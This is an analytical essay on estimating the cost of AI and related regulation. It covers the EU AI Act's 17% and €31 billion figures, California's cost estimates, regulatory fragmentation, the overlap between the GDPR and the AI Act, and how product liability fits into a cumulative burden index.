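US agencies have to estimate how many hours the public spends on each form they require. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, estimates that companies spend 14.2 million hours a year on their annual financial statements. Kalmenovitz (2023), in *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure*, used agencies' estimates from 1980 to 2020 to measure individual companies' exposure to regulation.

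The difficulty is working out which of thousands of forms apply to a given company. Kalmenovitz compared the wording of each rule with the company's annual report, then used the closest and most distant matches as examples of relevant and irrelevant rules to train a program to classify the rest. For Boeing, the examples included aviation-safety rules as relevant and derivatives-trading rules as irrelevant. The company's burden is the total for the rules the program classified as relevant, measured in rules, responses or hours.

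By this measure, federal paperwork took up the equivalent of 3.2% of American working hours in an average year, including the time patients and other private individuals spent filling in forms. Companies whose paperwork load grew lobbied more and hired less, and capital investment fell mainly at companies that were short of money or whose investments were hard to reverse. Kalmenovitz warns that these results do not establish cause and effect, because companies and regulators continually react to each other.

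The hours are agencies' own estimates, and many rested on the judgment of individual staff members. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 200 of these estimates in 2018. According to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Trebbi and colleagues compared their wage-based measure with the agencies' hours, leaving out individual income tax. Their cautious definition gave about half as many hours as the agencies' estimates and their broad one gave 121% as many. The yearly movements had a correlation of about 0.7, which is only modest support for the agencies' estimates because the data cover just 13 years.

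Kalmenovitz's method would suit AI companies better than an industry average, because it starts from a company's own description of its business. But it needs the kind of annual report that listed companies file, so it would miss most start-ups. It also covers only federal paperwork, so it would miss all state AI laws and any testing that federal forms don't cover.

### Where the 17% figure comes from

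Officials usually have to estimate costs before a law applies, when there are no payrolls to examine. The EU's standard cost model multiplies three numbers:

cost per company = price of an hour's work × hours per task × times per year.

If a report takes ten hours of an employee's time at €32 an hour, and the law requires it four times a year, it costs a company €1,280 a year. Multiplying by the number of companies gives a national or European total.

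The best-known cost figure for the AI Act, an overhead of 17%, comes from a calculation of this kind. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) prepared it for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They listed the activities that five planned requirements would involve, took times from the German statistical office's standard tables, and checked the results with companies and other experts. The work came to 20,581.5 minutes, or 343 hours. At €32 an hour that is €10,977, and extra staff, data and security testing brought the total to €29,277.

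| Requirement | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 9% |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | 15% |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 12% |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27% |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 37% |
| **Total** | **€29,277** | **100%** |

Renda and colleagues divided the yearly cost of €29,277 by €170,000, their figure for the development cost of an average AI system, and got 17.22%. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the size of the project. For a system that cost €10 million to develop, it would be about 0.3%. The percentage also compares a yearly cost with a one-off development cost, so it isn't quite an overhead in the ordinary sense.

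The main assumption behind the 17% is that the company would have spent nothing on the required measures without the rules. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the figure applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements already. Few makers of high-risk software can be in that position, since they'd have to sell it without ever having measured its accuracy.

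The study also gives a lower figure, €18,629 or 11%, which allows for work that companies already do. This is a better figure than 17%, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers assumed that existing practice could save at most half the cost. They gave the IT industry the full saving and ranked other industries by how much data they use. This reduced the total by only 9%, which would leave an overhead of about 16%. The rest of the reduction comes from assuming that other industries would learn quickly and largely catch up by 2025.

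The 17% estimate also leaves out some costs. An outside examination of a single system would add €16,800 to €23,000, or 10–14% of development cost. A company without a quality management system (documented procedures for design, testing and correction) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The estimate excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants because these vary so much between companies. It can therefore be too low for a new company, though it can be too high for a careful one.

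### From 17% to €31 billion

Mueller (2021) made the figure famous in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. CEPS suspected that he had applied the 17% to all European investment in AI. The study's highest projections for 2021 to 2025 support this, since they add up to €31.3 billion when every AI system is covered and no allowance is made for existing practice.

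But the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed would be about 10% of the total. With that share and the study's own allowance for existing practice, the five-year cost is about €2.4 billion. Most of the gap between the two totals therefore comes from how much of the market the law covers, rather than from the compliance cost per system.

Mueller defended the estimate by arguing, as Tech Monitor reported, that vague definitions and regulators' power to extend the high-risk list would increase the share of systems covered. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), he added that his figure included the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already have one. The €31 billion can be reproduced without that cost, so his point seems to fit another of his figures better, a cost of up to €400,000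 for a small business with one high-risk product.

Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that such a bill would cut profits by 40% at a company with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin. Most of that cost falls in the first year. Maintenance alone would take about 7% of the same profit, and a company that already has a suitable system would pay much less from the start.

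Most later work measures something different instead of correcting the number. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared the compliance costs of general-purpose models with the total investment needed to build one, which makes the percentage much smaller for expensive models. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the EU study for stopping at compliance costs, because these don't show who ends up paying or how rules affect consumers' trust. A study for the EU's Economic and Social Committee, EESC (2025), argues that the EU relies too much on estimates made before rules apply and proposes an index of what companies actually experience. For products such as X-ray software, the AI Act's main duties don't apply until 2028, so such an index couldn't yet show what those duties cost.

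The old figures are still cited. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites the 17% as a share of an AI system's total expense. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to compliance assessments, although Renda and colleagues priced the assessment separately. A €31 billion cost also still appeared in the headline of an opinion piece by the head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026).

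### California's estimates

California had economists estimate the cost of new privacy rules that also cover AI. One rule required companies to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data. Another required them to tell people about automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, and to let them opt out. The estimates apply to the original proposal, which the state later narrowed.

Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. He suspected that the official figures were too low, so he recalculated them using market rates for outside contractors. He also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours.

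| First-year estimate per company | Risk assessment | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Official hours | 120 | 240–360 |
| Official cost | $6,768 | $21,874–$32,810 |
| Same hours at Rinehart's contractor rates | $17,760 | $94,800–$142,200 |
| Hours according to Claude and Grok | 400–580 | 450–730 |
| Hours according to ChatGPT | 90–250 | 80–300 |

Rinehart makes a good point about wages. The official estimate assumes that employees do the work, while many small companies would have to hire someone. But his rate of $395 an hour for a front-end engineer seems high for routine website changes and would make a poor average for all companies.

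The chatbots' estimates are much weaker evidence. Rinehart concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted higher costs, but both ends of ChatGPT's range for automated decisions are below the official ones, the lower end far below. The chatbots agreed more on later years, for which all three estimated more work than the state did. None of their estimates came from observing a company comply, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic".

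A bigger problem is that Rinehart's ten-year totals are far higher than the state's estimates imply. The state expected risk assessments to cost $207 million in the first year and $31–62 million in each later year, which adds up to $0.5–0.8 billion over ten years, even without discounting future costs. Rinehart gives $4–7 billion. His totals for automated decisions are also about ten times what the official inputs produce, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The hourly figures are unaffected, but the ten-year totals are too unreliable to quote.

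He prefers a version in which all 52,326 companies under California's privacy law have to assess risks. In its middle scenario, the state assumed that half of them would. The duty applied only to certain uses of data, such as selling it or using it for significant decisions, so his version is better read as an upper limit.

Rinehart also looked at a proposed federal rule requiring quarterly reports from companies with very advanced models or large computing clusters. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or 333 hours each if all 15 reported. Trade associations called this far too low. Even Claude's estimate of 1,140 hours is only a little more than half of one employee's working year, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

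### Adding up the laws

Adding together the estimates for each law counts shared work more than once. Suppose the X-ray company needs 100 hours for a privacy assessment under the GDPR and 150 hours for a risk file under the AI Act. Both documents must describe the software, its users and the origin of its data, which takes 60 hours. The estimates add up to 250 hours, but the company works only 190. In general, if a and b are the hours each law would take alone and s is the hours of shared work, the total is a + b − s.

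The same mistake can inflate an estimate much more with quality management systems. The X-ray company needs one under the Medical Devices Regulation anyway. Anyone who attributes the full €193,000 to €330,000 to the AI Act, and then adds an estimate for device law, counts much of the system's cost twice. Voss noted that many industry-specific laws require such systems, although their requirements differ, so adapting an existing one still costs something.

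An analyst who subtracts the shared work must decide which law it belongs to. In the example, the AI Act adds only 90 hours if the analyst starts with the GDPR, and the GDPR adds only 40 if the analyst starts with the AI Act. Renda and colleagues treated work already done under the GDPR as existing practice, which is reasonable for estimating what the AI Act adds. But a total also needs a figure for the GDPR itself, and according to Voss, the Commission never estimated what complying with that law would cost. It calculated only what companies would save from having one set of rules across Europe.

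### When the cost is a safety test

The largest item in the AI Act estimate is robustness and accuracy, at 37%, which covers work such as attacking the system to find weaknesses, testing it in real-world conditions and retraining it if it fails. Documents, record-keeping and information for users make up 27%. A company that cut its compliance costs by a quarter could have dropped almost all of this paperwork or most of the testing, and the total would be the same either way.

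A Commission spokesperson told Tech Monitor that companies need to ensure robustness and accuracy anyway to sell their products. If so, the testing requirement costs them little but also adds little safety. If critics are right that it costs a lot, companies must now be testing much less than the law requires, so the law would make them test more. The extra testing might still be badly designed or not worth the money, but its high cost is not evidence that the rule produces only paperwork.

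The oil industry shows the same ambiguity. Its compliance wages fell after the 2005 deregulation, which looks like a saving. Five years later the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers, and the national commission that investigated it blamed lax oversight, among other causes. The fall in spending may or may not have contributed to the disaster, and the index would have recorded it the same way in either case.

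### Software that checks compliance

AI may make compliance cheaper. Marino, Hunter and colleagues tested whether language models can judge whether a system complies with the AI Act. Almost no technical documentation is public, so they had a model write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring and for monitoring exams. Some excerpts contained deliberate violations. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Ten language models then did the same.

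Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement score was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3-mini rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but also less accurate overall. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

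The experts are an imperfect standard, since they agreed only moderately with each other. One credit-scoring excerpt got ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Marino and colleagues suggest that this reflects how subjective such judgments are, and the experts had no court rulings or finished technical standards to guide them. Marino and colleagues also didn't measure how many hours or euros a model would save, so the results are only indirect evidence that models would make compliance cheaper.

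The models assessed documents, not working systems. A model might approve a well-written file about X-ray software that nobody had tested on women, and Marino and colleagues acknowledge that developers could write their documentation to pass the model's assessment. If one program writes the file and another approves it, the cost of compliance could fall almost to zero without any change in risk.

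Marino and Lane propose a more ambitious system of two programs. The "Inspector" would continuously check an AI system's data, logs and performance against the law, and the "Mechanic" would repair any problems it found, for example by correcting errors in the training data or retraining a biased model. This could reduce both paperwork and risk, but it is still only a design. The Inspector needs complete and accurate information, and verifying outside suppliers' data without direct access to it remains an open problem.

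Automation would also make the Regulation Index harder to interpret. The index treats a fall in compliance wages as a sign of deregulation. If software takes over the work of compliance staff, the index will fall even though every rule is still in force.

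## Do overlapping rules cost more than the sum of their parts?

The total a + b − s, which is the hours each law would take alone minus the shared work, leaves out the time a company needs to make the two laws fit together. Someone has to find out whether a term means the same thing in both, keep two files consistent, and deal with authorities that want different things. If r is the cost of this reconciling, the combined burden is

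T = a + b − s + r.

Two laws cost more than the sum of their parts only if r is larger than s.

Take the X-ray company's privacy assessment and AI risk file again. The hours are invented.

| | Easy to reconcile | Hard to reconcile |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy assessment alone | 100 | 100 |
| AI risk file alone | 150 | 150 |
| Shared work | −60 | −60 |
| Legal advice on differing definitions | +10 | +25 |
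| Keeping the two files consistent | +10 | +30 |
| Answering authorities that disagree | 0 | +35 |
| **Total** | **210** | **280** |
| Compared with 250 hours separately | 40 fewer | 30 more |

The two laws require the same things in both columns. The 70-hour difference comes entirely from how well the definitions match and whether the authorities talk to each other. The formula doesn't cover true conflicts, which more hours of work can't resolve.

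### What fragmentation costs American companies

Economists can't observe r directly, but they can compare companies that answer to many agencies with those that answer to few. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) did this for listed American companies in *Regulatory Fragmentation*. They call regulation fragmented when several federal agencies oversee the same topic. Fragmentation differs slightly from overlap, since one agency can enforce two overlapping laws, but rules are probably harder to reconcile when different agencies write them.

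The three economists used a program to sort the text of the *Federal Register* from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, such as aviation safety and health insurance. For each topic and year, they worked out the share w of the words that each agency had written. The topic's fragmentation is

F = 1 − Σ w²,

where the sum runs over all agencies. A topic that one agency handles alone scores 0. If one agency writes 75% of the words and another writes 25%, the score is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. That is about the level of nuclear materials, one of the least fragmented topics. Government purchasing from small businesses, which many agencies deal with, scores about 0.95.

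A company's score is the average of the topic scores, weighted by how much of its annual report is about each topic. The final sample had 60,573 company-years, according to a 2026 summary by Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova.

Companies with higher scores had higher costs, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth. An earlier draft, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), gives the size of these effects. When a company's score was one standard deviation higher, a difference of only 0.027, its administrative and selling costs the next year were higher by about 1% of its assets. For a company with $100 million in assets, that is roughly $1 million a year. Productivity was lower by 3.2% of a standard deviation and return on assets by about 5% of one, both small compared with the usual differences between companies. The draft also reports that sales grew 4.2% more slowly and assets 5.7% more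 slowly, but it doesn't make clear whether these figures are also fractions of a standard deviation.

In these comparisons, companies whose topics were covered by the same amount of regulatory text spent more when more agencies had written it. The amount of regulation alone therefore doesn't explain the higher costs, which suggests that, on average, r is larger than s.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also tried to find out why fragmentation is costly. If two agencies both require a company to track its pollution, their rules are duplicative. If one wants metric units and the other imperial units, the rules are also inconsistent. Agencies that write a document together are unlikely to contradict each other in it, so if inconsistency is costly, fragmentation should cost less on topics where joint documents are common. The effect on costs was smaller for companies that dealt mostly with such topics,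 but only by about a fifth. The economists conclude that inconsistency matters more than duplication. The draft's cost figures only weakly support this, since most of the cost remained where agencies cooperated. But those companies also had to follow some rules that agencies wrote alone, so the test may understate the benefit of cooperation.

The score also has a weakness in that it can rise when companies have less to read. Suppose a lead agency writes 90 words on a topic and a second agency writes 10, which gives a score of 0.18. If the lead agency cuts its output to 30 words, the score roughly doubles to 0.375. Something like this may have happened after the 2016 election, when fragmentation rose for energy conservation and endangered species while the volume of text on both fell. Controlling for the amount of text reduces this problem but may not remove it.

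The results may not apply well to the X-ray company. Financial companies faced the most fragmentation and medical companies some of the least, probably because the Food and Drug Administration dominates the medical field. The study also covers only federal agencies and listed companies. It is observational, so something else could have raised both fragmentation and costs, though the economists compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry.

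### Complexity in Spain and in an experiment

Spain's national government and 17 regions all make rules, so its companies often face several layers of them. De Lucio and Mora-Sanguinetti (2021), in *New Dimensions of Regulatory Complexity and their Economic Cost*, divided complexity into the number of rules, how hard they are to read, and how often they refer to each other. They analysed 8,171 regional regulations containing 61 million words. Regional laws referred to other rules 11 times on average, compared with 18 in Aragon and 3 in Navarre. A 1% improvement in readability was associated with 0.07% higher productivity per hour, and 1% fewer cross-references with 0.02% less congestion in the courts.

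Cross-references matter for r because a reader has to look up each one. But they can also save work. When a law adopts another law's definition by cross-reference, it removes a possible inconsistency between the two.

Mora-Sanguinetti, Quintana and colleagues (2023), in *Sector-level economic effects of regulatory complexity*, sorted 206,777 regulations from 1995 to 2020 by industry and region. They associate each increase in their complexity index with a 0.7% fall in an industry's share of employment. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the abstract refers to an increase in the index, while the introduction refers to one additional "regulatory case". The losses were concentrated in small and young firms. Mora-Sanguinetti's later article for the Bank of Spain, *Spain's regulatory complexity*, estimates that 10% more regulation leads to 0.5% fewer jobs in firms with under ten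 workers.

Most of these results are about the volume of rules and don't isolate overlap. The closest finding in the Spanish work is that environmental rules could encourage companies to adopt cleaner technology when national and regional rules matched, but could discourage it when they were inconsistent. This fits the American evidence that inconsistency is costly.

In *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, Colliard and Georg (2023) observed people trying to follow rules, which neither set of studies did. They first borrowed a method from computer science, treating a rulebook as a program that takes in facts about a company and returns a decision. For example, one international banking rule gives claims on banks in OECD countries a risk weight of 20%, so a fifth of their value counts when a bank works out how much capital it needs. Written as a program, the rule returns a weight of 0.2 if the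 asset is a claim, the issuer is a bank, and the issuer's country is in the OECD.

The program's operators are its instructions, such as "if", "and" and the step that sets the weight. Its operands are the things those instructions work on, such as "bank", "OECD" and 0.2. Counting them gives several possible measures of complexity, including the number of rules and the number of different operands.

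Colliard and Georg tested the measures on 118 finance students in Paris. Each student got nine short rulebooks, drawn at random from 38 that a program had generated, and used them to calculate a figure for the same imaginary bank. The students were right 68.6% of the time. Among rulebooks of the same length, one more rule lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and one more operand added 13 seconds to the average of 132. Of the five measures they tested besides length, only these two explained mistakes or time better than length alone.

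The result gives some support to RegData, because the number of rules in this experiment is close to a restriction count. But the generated rules were all much alike, so the experiment doesn't address Short's objection that real requirements differ greatly in weight.

The students also used one rulebook at a time, so the experiment didn't measure r. An adapted version could give one group a single rulebook and another group the same requirements split between two rulebooks with different vocabularies. The second group would have more operands to learn, much as companies in the EU have to learn who is a "controller" under the GDPR and who is a "deployer" under the AI Act. Its extra time and mistakes would be a direct estimate of the burden of reconciling the two rulebooks.

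### The European Parliament's study

The most detailed account of overlapping AI rules is a legal analysis, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), which compared the AI Act with nine other bodies of law for the European Parliament's industry committee. Graux and colleagues read the laws and reviewed academic and policy literature, looking for overlaps, gaps and contradictions.

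| Body of law | Where it meets the AI Act |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Impact assessments, information for the people affected, records, security |
| Data Act | Access to data from connected products; authorities may request the same data under both laws |
| Data Governance Act | Safeguards when data from real-world tests leave the EU |
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments by the largest platforms; AI-generated content |
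| Digital Markets Act | Little so far, because its list of core platform services doesn't include AI systems |
| Cybersecurity Act | Voluntary security certificates that might also serve as evidence for the AI Act |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security requirements for digital products |
| NIS2 | Risk management and incident reports in critical sectors |
| New Legislative Framework | The common template for EU product law, which the AI Act's high-risk rules follow |

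Graux and colleagues conclude that many of the duties are reasonable individually, but that together they often produce duplicate, inconsistent or unclear requirements. They add that this discourages companies from using AI and delays products. Their legal analysis makes these effects plausible but can't establish them, because they didn't measure hours, costs or delays. They acknowledge that the AI Act is too new for firm evidence on its effects.

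The study also covers only part of the cumulative burden. The AI Act and nine other bodies of law form 45 pairs, and the study examines only the nine that include the AI Act. It leaves out liability, which the Parliament's legal affairs committee had examined separately. This is a large omission for the X-ray company, because the threat of lawsuits affects how much it spends on complying with nearly every other law. The study also predates the 2026 amendments.

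### Two assessments of one hiring tool

The clearest duplication is between two impact assessments. A city government that uses AI to rank job applicants must assess the risks to their personal data under the GDPR and the effects on their fundamental rights under the AI Act. These are the main parts of each assessment, under the two laws as originally adopted.

| Part | Data-protection assessment | Fundamental-rights assessment | Same work? |
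|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The use of data is likely to create a high risk, judged case by case | The AI Act lists the use as high-risk, and the user is of a covered type, such as a public body | No |
| Description | How and why the city uses the data | How the city uses the system, for how long and how often | Mostly |
| People | Those whose data the city uses | Everyone the system is likely to affect | Mostly |
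| Risks | Risks to those people's rights and freedoms | Specific harms to the people and groups affected | Mostly |
| Necessity | Whether the use of data is necessary and proportionate | No separate section | No |
| Human oversight | Only where it is a safeguard | Required | Partly |
| Response | Measures to address the risks | What the city will do if harm occurs, including how it handles complaints | Partly |
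| Authority | The data-protection authority, if a high risk remains | The market-surveillance authority, which gets the results | No |

The longest parts of the two documents probably repeat each other, although the trigger, the legal tests and the authority differ. Under the AI Act, if a data-protection assessment already covers a point, the fundamental-rights assessment only has to complement it. The city could therefore write one document with a few extra sections, and s would be large.

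The differences keep r from being zero. The GDPR requires the city to judge how likely and how severe the harm is in its own case, but the AI Act's high-risk label depends mainly on the type of use. As Graux and colleagues point out, a system can be high-risk under one law and not under the other. They also describe a case where the supplier of a hiring tool issues an update that changes how it works. The supplier must recheck its own compliance, but it is less clear whether and when the employer must redo both of its assessments, and the employer may not understand what changed.

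The duplication affects fewer organisations than people in the debate suggest. A private company that uses the same tool to hire staff usually needs only the data-protection assessment, because the AI Act's assessment duty applies mainly to employers that are public bodies or provide public services. But covered employers may each have to repeat nearly the same work. If 200 cities use one tool in the same way and each spends 40 hours on its assessment, the total is 8,000 hours. The AI Act lets a city rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, so the real total could be much lower.

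Graux and colleagues argue that the duplication is more than a simple mistake, because the two assessments follow different logics and merging them could weaken what is distinctive about each. An applicant might have no complaint about how the city handled her data and still be turned down for a job because the system ranks people with career breaks too low. The data-protection assessment might catch this, but the other assessment is required to check for it.

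### Logs, security and incident reports

Graux and colleagues see a risk that companies will have to maintain parallel record-keeping systems. The GDPR requires records of how an organisation uses personal data, and the AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs. This overlap looks smaller than the one between the assessments. A GDPR record might state that a hospital processes scans for diagnosis, while an AI log shows what the software did at a particular time. Neither can replace the other, so s is small.

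Logs could also cause a conflict, because they may contain personal data that someone asks the company to erase. Graux and colleagues describe such rights as practically infeasible once the data are in logs or in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This seems too pessimistic for logs, because the GDPR's right to erasure exempts data that a law requires a company to keep. Model weights are a harder problem, because there is often no reliable way to find and remove one person's data from them.

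Lawmakers coordinated better on cybersecurity. If a high-risk AI system is also a digital product under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that act's security requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's, provided the maker's declaration of conformity demonstrates it. The maker can also use one declaration for all the product laws that apply. The cybersecurity provision doesn't help the X-ray company, because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts its product. But the AI Act, as adopted, lets the company keep a single set of technical documents for both device law and AI law.

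Overlapping rules may be most burdensome to reconcile in incident reports, because companies have to write them in a hurry. Graux and colleagues note that an organisation in a critical sector might have to report one event under the AI Act, NIS2 and the GDPR, possibly to three authorities with different deadlines. It would have to file all three reports only if the event met all three definitions. A stolen laptop with patient data on it is a data breach but not usually an AI incident. For medical devices, the AI Act as adopted also requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, leaving injuries to device law. A single reporting portal could reduce the remaining work.

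Some of the shared work is useful for every law. Nannini and colleagues argue that a company selling an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using other software, should begin with a complete list of what the agent does, which data and systems it uses, and whom it affects. The company needs this list for the AI Act, the GDPR and security law, but only has to make it once. The more laws apply, the more work the company saves by reusing it.

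### The case for overlap

Even if overlap costs more, it may be worth the money. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument that government agencies can back each other up, just as backup parts keep a machine working when one part fails. Removing every duplicate makes an organisation look efficient but leaves it with no backup to catch mistakes.

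Suppose each of two inspectors misses a dangerous fault in X-ray software 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But inspectors often make the same mistakes, because they have similar training or read the same documents. If p is the chance that each misses the fault and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both miss it is

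p² + ρp(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 5.5%. The second inspector still helps, but much less than the simple multiplication suggests. If each inspector also takes less care because the other is there, the benefit could disappear.

The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that agencies with overlapping powers should usually coordinate, for example by consulting each other or writing rules together, and that merging the agencies is often not the best answer. In the formula, coordination reduces r while keeping the second check. The American finding that fragmentation costs less where agencies write documents together supports this, though the difference was modest.

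The fragmentation research contains other hints of a benefit. Kalmenovitz and colleagues accept that a duplicate requirement can give added assurance that a company has met it. They also found that companies facing more agencies spent less on lobbying, probably because it was less clear whom to lobby, which could make regulators harder to influence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* describes a study suggesting that fragmented oversight stops marginal takeovers but also works as a screening mechanism. None of this shows that products became safer, because the studies measured effects on companies, not on their customers.

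Reusing work can also weaken the second check. The X-ray company can save time with little risk by writing one description of its software for both authorities. It would save more time by also giving both the same test results, but if the test set had too few scans of women, both inspectors would miss the same fault.

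## Can data, product, liability and AI rules go into one index?

The X-ray company can record the hours it spends on data, device and AI rules. It can't do the same for most of liability law, which lets the company build its software as it likes but makes it pay if a defect injures a patient. An index that covers all four kinds of law has to combine hours of work with a risk of losing money, and whoever builds the index has to choose how to convert one into the other.

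### Why the four kinds of law have no common unit

Data-protection and AI law are the easiest to code, because their articles mostly list what a company must do. It is harder to decide when two entries describe the same thing. CCIA Europe points out that EU law treats automated decisions in three ways. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The platform-work directive covers systems whose decisions significantly affect people, even if a human reviews the result. The AI Act's rules depend on the risk of the whole system.

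The same company also has different roles under different laws. The X-ray company is a "controller" under the GDPR when it decides to train on patients' scans, usually a "processor" when it analyses scans on a hospital's behalf, and a "provider" under the AI Act. A hospital that retrains the software on its own patients' scans might become a provider as well, so a duty can move from one organisation to another.

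Product law sets goals and leaves most of the detail to technical standards. One sentence in the MDR requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management, information security and testing. To show compliance, a company normally follows international standards for medical software (IEC 62304), risk management (ISO 14971) and quality systems (ISO 13485), which it has to buy. The standards are voluntary, but a company that does something else has to convince its testing body that the alternative is as good. A word count of the law, like RegData's, would leave out these standards.

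Liability law has no list of tasks at all. Its cost to the company is an expected value:

expected liability per scan = p × c × D,

where p is the probability that the software causes harm, c is the probability that the injured patient makes a successful claim, and D is the average damages. Suppose the software causes a serious missed finding in 1 of every 10,000 scans, 5% of those patients win compensation, and the average award is €200,000. The expected liability is 0.0001 × 0.05 × €200,000 = €1 per scan, or €100,000 a year if hospitals use the software on 100,000 scans.

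The statute doesn't give the chance of harm, the chance of a successful claim or the size of the damages. The chance of harm depends on the software and on how carefully radiologists check its output. The chance of a successful claim depends on whether patients learn that the software missed something and on what a lawsuit costs them. Damages vary between national courts. Insurance replaces the company's uncertain liability cost with a premium it can look up, but the premium also covers the insurer's own costs and profit. Insurers have probably seen too few claims about medical AI to price the risk well.

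The burden includes expected damages but excludes fines for breaking rules, because under EU product law a company can owe damages even if it followed every rule. Expected liability is therefore a cost of being subject to the law. It still differs in kind from the cost of an hour of form-filling, because the injured patient receives the money.

### How the Product Liability Directive connects the layers

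The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes expected liability depend on compliance with other laws. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive.

An injured patient normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Defects inside a neural network are hard to find, so the directive requires courts to presume one in some situations. They must do so if the company fails to disclose evidence it was obliged to hand over, if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage, or if the patient shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against that kind of damage. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

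Suppose the X-ray software misses a woman's collapsed lung, and her lawyer shows that the maker never collected the clinical evidence on women that the MDR required. The court would presume the software was defective. If breaches like this raise the share of injured patients who win from 5% to 15%, the company's expected liability rises from €100,000 to €300,000 a year. An index therefore can't score device law and liability law separately, because any estimate of liability depends on the assumed level of compliance with device law.

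The presumption connects some laws more closely than others. Breaching the GDPR wouldn't trigger it because the GDPR isn't a product-safety law, though it gives people a separate right to compensation. Breaching the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably will trigger it where those requirements protect against injury, as the one for suitable training data does. For the X-ray software, that can't happen before the requirements apply in August 2028. Forgetting to enter a product in a public register presumably wouldn't trigger it, since registration doesn't prevent injury.

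The disclosure rule also means that a technical file no inspector ever opens may become the best evidence in court for either the company or the patient.

Complying with the rules protects a company much less than breaking them harms it. Courts consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, but compliance is a full defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

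### American laws that reward compliance

Some American statutes protect companies that follow a recognised framework. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against claims that its poor security led to a data breach. The business must have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Under the Texas AI act, a company can escape liability for a violation it discovers itself, for example through adversarial testing. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one.

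Neither defence would help the X-ray company against a patient whose collapsed lung it missed, because the Ohio law is about data breaches and only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas act. For injuries, ordinary American product law is closer to the European approach than these statutes suggest. The 1998 *Restatement*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of product liability law, treats a product that breaches a safety regulation as defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. Compliance counts in the company's favour but doesn't rule out a finding that the product is defective.

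Expected liability for a medical device can also depend on how it reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval by the Food and Drug Administration blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. The lighter clearance procedure, which most AI imaging software uses, generally doesn't block them. Two similar products could therefore have very different expected liabilities.

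Because of these defences, hours spent on compliance can reduce expected liability, which is another part of the index. For example, a security programme might take 150 hours a year, or €4,800 at the €32 an hour used in the Commission's AI Act study, and reduce expected liability for data breaches from €40,000 to €25,000. An index that adds the hours but leaves out the €15,000 saving would show a higher burden for a company that is financially better off.

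### The available data

Building an index starts with a list of duties. Two research teams have made datasets of AI law that could supply part of that list. One team coded whole documents, and the other coded individual provisions.

The first dataset is AGORA, from researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues report in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that it contained several hundred laws, regulations and standards when it opened in July 2024, and that it covered US federal law from 2020 to 2023 most thoroughly. An annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover the risks the document governs, the harms it is meant to prevent, its methods, its incentives for compliance and the sectors it addresses. A second annotator then reviews the result.

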